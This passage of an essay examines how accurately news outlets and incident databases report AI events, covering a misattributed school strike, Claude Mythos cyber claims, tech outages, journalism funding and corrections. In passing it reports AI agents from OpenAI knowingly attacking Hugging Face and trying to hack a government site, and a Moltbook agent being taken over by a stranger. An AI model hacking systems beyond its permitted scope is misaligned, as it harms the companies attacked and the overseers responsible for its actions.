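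The method may also filter out corrections. An article arguing that AI did not cause a strike describes neither harm from AI nor a risk of it, so the software would probably discard it as unrelated. Articles repeating the claim that AI caused the strike do fit the definition of an incident, so the monitor could keep collecting them however many corrections newspapers published.

Counting the duplicates separately also inflates the death toll. The lowest figures in the four entries that give a toll add up to 620 deaths, about four times the minimum of 157 established by Airwars (2026). The software presumably treated the summaries as separate events because they name different systems and give different death tolls. In late November the entries of 13 March, 14 April and 2 May still linked the school deaths to AI. The OECD labels such text as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent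 the organisation's official views. Its methodology names three OpenAI models released between May 2024 and January 2025, so newer models might avoid some of these mistakes.

The AI Incident Database handled the strike better. Its only entry for the attack itself, *Incident 1492*, mentions that the military may have relied on outdated data and links to the Guardian article, whose headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing." Yet editors created the entry between May and July, well after that article appeared, and in August it still listed Claude and Maven as "alleged implicated" systems. An automatic label gives "AI" as the main cause, so a researcher who searched for incidents caused by AI would find the strike.

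A database of allegations could reasonably keep such an entry, because this allegation was serious enough for the military to look into. Futurism, citing The New York Times, reported in March that investigators were asking whether AI models were to blame. But an entry can record the history of an allegation and also state clearly that nobody has substantiated it. Readers can't tell from the word "alleged" whether the evidence has since grown stronger or weaker.

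These mistakes can spread into research. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, used 9,705 news articles from three databases. It took one article per incident from each database so that famous incidents would not dominate. This rule is sensible, but it would not catch an event that one database had entered five times under different titles. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification. Searching the OECD's monitor for "Minab" would quickly turn up many errors.

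### The missing error rate

None of these studies measures how often AI news is wrong. Tone, topic and number of incidents are easier to measure, but a false story can score the same as a true one on each. In Piper and Pearman's system, the Air Force drone story would count as a story of caution whether or not the simulation had taken place, and its retraction might well count as one too.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) checked claims in a large sample of newspaper articles and found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain made-up claims. The study covers articles written by AI, not articles about AI. The ratio also doesn't show how common such claims were. It would be the same if they appeared in 1 per cent of human-written articles and 8.2 per cent of AI-generated ones, or in 5 per cent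 and 41 per cent.

A similar check would be fairly simple for coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion. Researchers could draw 400 articles at random from the last ten days of July and compare each with the reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators published in August. They could check whether each article correctly reported whose benchmark it was, whether the agents had hacked Modal itself, and whether one agent or many took part. A sample of that size would estimate the share of articles with an error to within about five percentage points. The researchers should record separately whether a reporter could have known the right answer in July, because a careful reporter could still have made some of these errors.

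Even a good error rate for that case would not apply to all AI news. Researchers can check stories only where logs, court papers or an investigation exist, and those stories usually attracted the most scrutiny.

### Coverage and public worry

Alarming news may have made people worried about AI. Allaham and colleagues cite earlier research in which coverage of science and technology influenced public opinion. But a poll that finds people are worried can't establish the cause, even if worry and alarming coverage increase together.

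*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a study of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI and more negative sentiment after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In the same months, millions of people tried the chatbot themselves, and some began to wonder about their jobs. If public worry rose, the headlines, people's own experience, or both may have caused it. Public worry can also affect coverage, because editors commission stories about what already worries their readers.

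Comparing countries doesn't show whether news coverage shapes opinion. If a poll found that North Americans worried more about AI than Indians did, that would fit Piper and Pearman's finding of more negative news in North America, but differences in wages, politics or the kinds of jobs that AI might replace could also explain it. Comparing the readers of different newspapers within one country doesn't settle the question either, since people who are already anxious may choose more alarming newspapers. *Perception Gaps* also cites a 2023 survey by Elsey and Moss in which Americans generally expected AI to do more good than harm. If negative coverage determined opinion, Americans should have been less hopeful, since North America had the most negative coverage. However, opinions may have changed a great deal since then, and few Americans get all their news from the newspapers in Piper and Pearman's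 sample.

Surveying the same people before and after they hear about a danger is more informative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this with the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. It measured how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority they thought the danger deserved, and it tested whether answers shifted more among people new to the subject. Little else happens to an audience during a talk, so any change in their answers is probably at least partly due to the talk. But people who go to hear about existential risk are already interested in it, and a whole talk is likely to be more persuasive than a headline.

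Experiments that randomly assign readers different news stories avoid the problem that people choose which news they follow, but they are poorly suited to measuring long-term effects. One article may change a reader's answer to a question asked ten minutes later, but the claim about the press is that years of such articles have changed what people believe.

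## How specialist and general reporters correct errors, and where they fail

Nobody seems to have measured whether specialist reporters make fewer mistakes about AI than general reporters do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, has dealt with both. He wrote that reporters on Tarbell Center fellowships had read the paper before they called him, and that their articles had "much fewer factual errors" than he was used to. His comments appear on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants.

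Hobbhahn was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell, so he is a sympathetic source, but his explanation is believable. For instance, a reporter who had opened the published ExploitGym paper would not have called the benchmark internal to OpenAI.

### Who the specialists are and how they earn their money

The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. The newsletter takes no advertising and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up to give away their fortune. Unlike most newspapers, Transformer states a point of view. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says that society may be close to developing AI that radically reshapes it, and that such AI could pose serious risks.

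Platformer, Casey Newton's newsletter, sells subscriptions and sponsorships. 404 Media is owned by its reporters and funded by subscriptions and advertising. Defence trade sites such as DefenseScoop depend mostly on advertising and events, often sold to companies that also supply the military. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that checks developers' claims, takes grants and commissions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that is one of Epoch's best-known benchmarks.

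These outlets therefore all have somebody to please. A trade site's editors may hesitate to annoy an advertiser, and a newsletter writer who depends on subscribers may hesitate to tell them unwelcome things.

### Four ways to catch an error

Specialists caught most of the errors in the 2023 to 2026 cases with one of four methods, but they also made mistakes with each method.

| Method | What it established | A specialist's mistake |
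|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and system cards | Some of OpenAI's agents knew they were attacking a real company | Shambaugh misread a figure in the Tsinghua study of Moltbook |
| Testing a claim directly | 404 Media showed that a stranger could take over a Moltbook agent | Wiz treated free registrations as evidence of "fleets of bots" |
| Knowing how a system works | The War Zone saw that the Air Force drone's design made little sense | Semafor went from how targeting usually works to "not AI" |
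| Keeping a dated timeline | OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only after Hugging Face had announced it | Willison's timeline gave Modal's customer a weak access key, when there was none |

In every mistake in the last column except Willison's slip, the specialist had good evidence for one claim and used it to support a bigger one. General reporters do this too, but readers are more likely to trust a specialist who does it.

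Expertise also gives little protection against careless copying. The New York Times published a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI tool's summary of his views, according to *AI in journalism*, the trade publication Press Gazette's list of such mishaps (Tobitt, 2026). Ars Technica, a specialist site, had made almost the same error that February.

### Was Claude Mythos a leap in hacking?

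On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software. The company said that AI models had become strikingly good at finding software weaknesses, known as vulnerabilities, and working out how to exploit them, and that the new model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are different skills, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

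Most early commentators either believed or doubted Anthropic's Mythos announcement as a whole. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stated as fact that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". That complaint was fair, because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate.

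One outside body, Britain's AI Security Institute, was able to test the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute called it "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. It found continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

Quinn, writing about the same evaluation for the technology site Digit, reported that the "jury is still out" on the "much-hyped" model. He was right that the institute could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. But a line above the article described the model as powerful on isolated tasks and weaker on complex chains of attack. That could be true, since a model may improve most at what it still does worst, but a reader of that line would have missed the main news that the model had improved on long attacks.

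Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, assessed the two skills separately. For exploits, the researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted each model's score against its date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

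The review also explained why some people had found the two models equally good. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier, weaker one was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks in those comparisons were also so nearly solved that a better model could score only slightly higher.

Epoch said the index "unambiguously" suggested a big jump, which is a little strong because the two models' intervals overlap. Many of the scores also came from the developers' own documents. But the appendix lists where the scores came from, including those the researchers read off other people's charts, so a critic can check them.

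The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This did not prove a leap in the models' ability, though a headline writer could easily have presented it that way. Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million in free use of its models at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them.

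The best check came from curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found flaws any better than earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and an unusually well-inspected one. Epoch concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The curl result gives little support to the claim about false alarms, although the maintainers thought there had been few.

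Anthropic was therefore right to call Mythos a "leap" in exploits, but a leap in finding flaws remains unproven. The sceptics were right to ask for outside evidence, but wrong if they concluded that the whole announcement was hype. Mowshowitz had argued in *Claude Mythos #3*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's documents, that Mythos did not break from the trend after allowing for its size and the time that had passed. That argument conflicts with Epoch's result less than it seems to, because Epoch did not adjust for size.

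Specialists had also spread the early excitement. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes podcasts about AI risk, had released an explainer video within days of the announcement. Its host, Wiblin, later revisited his own coverage, which few newspapers do. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered critics who thought he had been too alarmist and said he was "50/50" on whether they were right.

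Epoch's review came out nine weeks after the announcement, too late for reporters on deadline in April. They could still have asked Anthropic whether the leap was in finding flaws or exploiting them, and what evidence it had for each.

### The outages of November 2026

General reporters can also do this well. Within a week in November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Many people suspected a cyberattack or a malfunctioning AI. On 19 November the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

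The article then explained how AI might still have played a part. AI tools have been finding large numbers of software flaws, so organisations are hurrying to install fixes, and a hurried fix can break the system it is meant to protect. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this had happened at the NSA after an urgent warning about PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. But Microsoft said that neither AI nor agents had caused its outage. The reporters kept the two cases apart rather than blaming AI for the whole series or clearing it completely.

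*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) has a headline that is weaker than the article, because it puts AI beside the outages without saying how they are connected. In an update on 25 November, the reporters also added a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system to the list of troubles in the first paragraph. They explained much further down that the attack was a separate event and that they had learned of it from one unnamed person. Anyone who read only the opening could have taken the attack as evidence that hackers were behind everything.

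Rumours spread widely in the meantime. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, Futurism, 2026) described a Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes that predicted a technological disaster on 17 November, perhaps "an AI takeover". PBS News published a fact check, *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026), on the predicted day.

Sabin (2026), in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, an Axios exclusive, reported that suspected bots had written about 30 per cent of the conspiratorial posts about the outages. The figure came from PeakMetrics, a company that sells social media monitoring, and is hard to interpret without knowing the bots' share of other posts. The article gives that share only for an outage at Workday, a business software company, where bots wrote 34 per cent of the conspiratorial posts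 and 27 per cent of the others. If that outage is typical, bots wrote only a slightly larger share of the conspiratorial posts than of other posts, and people wrote most of the conspiratorial ones.

Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day of its outage, while people were still waiting for a clear explanation. Until a company explains a failure, reporters have no solid information to counter the rumours.

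### Donors who worry about AI

The Tarbell Center pays for reporters to cover AI. Its one-year fellowship has three months of training and nine months in a newsroom, and past hosts include CBS News, *MIT Technology Review* and *TIME*, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Manifund's database shows that Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89 per cent of it and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, another 8 per cent.

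Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, had criticised Moskovitz's and Tallinn's influence on the AI debate. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she named them as two of three donors who had funded hundreds of organisations concerned with AI wiping out humanity. She complained that journalists quote these organisations' warnings without mentioning their funders or the movements they belong to, such as effective altruism. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work.

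She doesn't discuss Tarbell in that article, but its grants make her questions more pressing, because the same donors now help pay the reporters who would have to ask them. They are good questions, and reporters should also put them to people who say AI is safe. But the answers can't settle whether a warning is true, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face no matter who funds the people worried about it.

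Weiss-Blatt's own evidence suggests that reader demand is another reason for alarming coverage. She cites a tweet in which a Guardian writer said his piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Editors would have a reason to publish frightening stories even if no donor had taken an interest.

The sharpest dispute over Tarbell concerned an autumn 2025 NBC News story by a Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. The Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, also funds Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

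The institute's $150,000 is less than 1 per cent of what Tarbell has received. But the institute was a party to the story, so NBC should have told readers about the money from the start. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre never directs coverage, and that OpenAI was attacking the reporters "instead of addressing the factual findings". Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in coverage decisions.

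The education writer Stephen Downes pointed out that this defence leaves out the influence Tarbell has already had by picking the fellows. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic skill and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. That may be true, but people who apply to spend a year covering advanced AI probably already think it is important. A newsroom that gets an AI reporter at someone else's expense will also run more stories about AI than it otherwise would. Donors can therefore affect how much coverage a subject gets without editing the stories.

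Other critics suspect a bias towards Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors. The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). If the funding led to favourable coverage, Tarbell's fellows should be noticeably gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI, but nobody seems to have checked this systematically. Tani was uneasy about the arrangement and thought editors should think twice about it, but wrote that the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of both companies.

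Philanthropists with other concerns also pay for AI reporting. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Pulitzer Center announces up to $25,000 each for nine journalists and accuses big technology companies of promoting "extinction narratives". It now requires every fellow to plan how affected communities and policymakers will use the reporting, which is closer to campaigning than Tarbell's published rules are.

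### Personal ties and company money

Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, criticised OpenAI in Platformer over the Hugging Face attack. Bad news for OpenAI may benefit Anthropic, though the same column also described worrying behaviour by Anthropic's models. Transformer's rules would have allowed him to write about OpenAI with a disclosure, but not to cover Anthropic directly. That rule is safer for a publication with several reporters, but it would force a newsletter built around one writer to ignore one of the most important companies on its beat.

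Newton has since gained another tie. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported in October that Tarbell would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Newton and Kevin Roose make for NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Newton would need to tell listeners about both his fiancé and the grant.

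AI companies also give money to the press. OpenAI is giving the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, another $5 million and $3 million in technology credits over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI's Tom Rubin said the company did this for its mission, not out of commercial necessity. The credits are less selfless than the cash. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) noted that newsrooms would spend credits from an earlier round on ChatGPT and other tools that OpenAI charges for. OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* lists further programmes, including one that pays for AI engineers at major local news organisations.

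Licensing deals may matter more, because they involve the outlets that cover AI most. The Associated Press and the owners of The Wall Street Journal, the Guardian and Ars Technica have licensed material to OpenAI. The New York Times has the opposite conflict, because it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023.

These licensing arrangements haven't prevented critical stories. For example, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hack an Education Department site, though under a mild headline. The licence could have influenced that headline, but busy editors also write bland headlines about companies that pay them nothing. Disclosures help readers know where to look for bias, but readers still have to check the story.

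### Do corrections reach the people who saw the error?

There is little research on whether corrections reach readers of AI news, but studies of political news are discouraging. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler's *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (2018) used records of Americans' web browsing during the 2016 election campaign and found that fact checks of false stories almost never reached the people who had read those stories. A correction on the original page is more likely to reach them, but only if they return to the page.

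Even readers who see a correction may keep using the false information. Johnson and Seifert, in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas. Fewer did so when the reports gave another cause.

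That result suggests that corrections work better when they say what did happen. For example, "An old record listed the school as a military building" should work better than "AI did not choose the school". The Semafor and Guardian corrections both gave this kind of explanation, but Ars Technica's short retraction notice did not.

Outlets also have a reason to correct errors quietly. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues found in *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) that corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. An editor who thinks only of the outlet's reputation might prefer to change the text without telling readers.

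Copies of a wire story may also stay out of date. The Canadian site CP24 still carries the 19 November version of the outage story, which doesn't mention the CIA breach. Specialist corrections have a different weakness, in that they tend not to reach general readers. In a 2024 essay that Weiss-Blatt quotes, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that the best technology journalism tends to appear in publications for readers who already know the subject. Someone who saw an alarming headline about Mythos on a general news site in April was unlikely to open Epoch's newsletter in June.

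Email newsletters have an advantage in correcting errors because they can send the correction to nearly everyone who received the mistake, though some won't open it. Transformer promises to correct any significant error both on its website and in a later edition.
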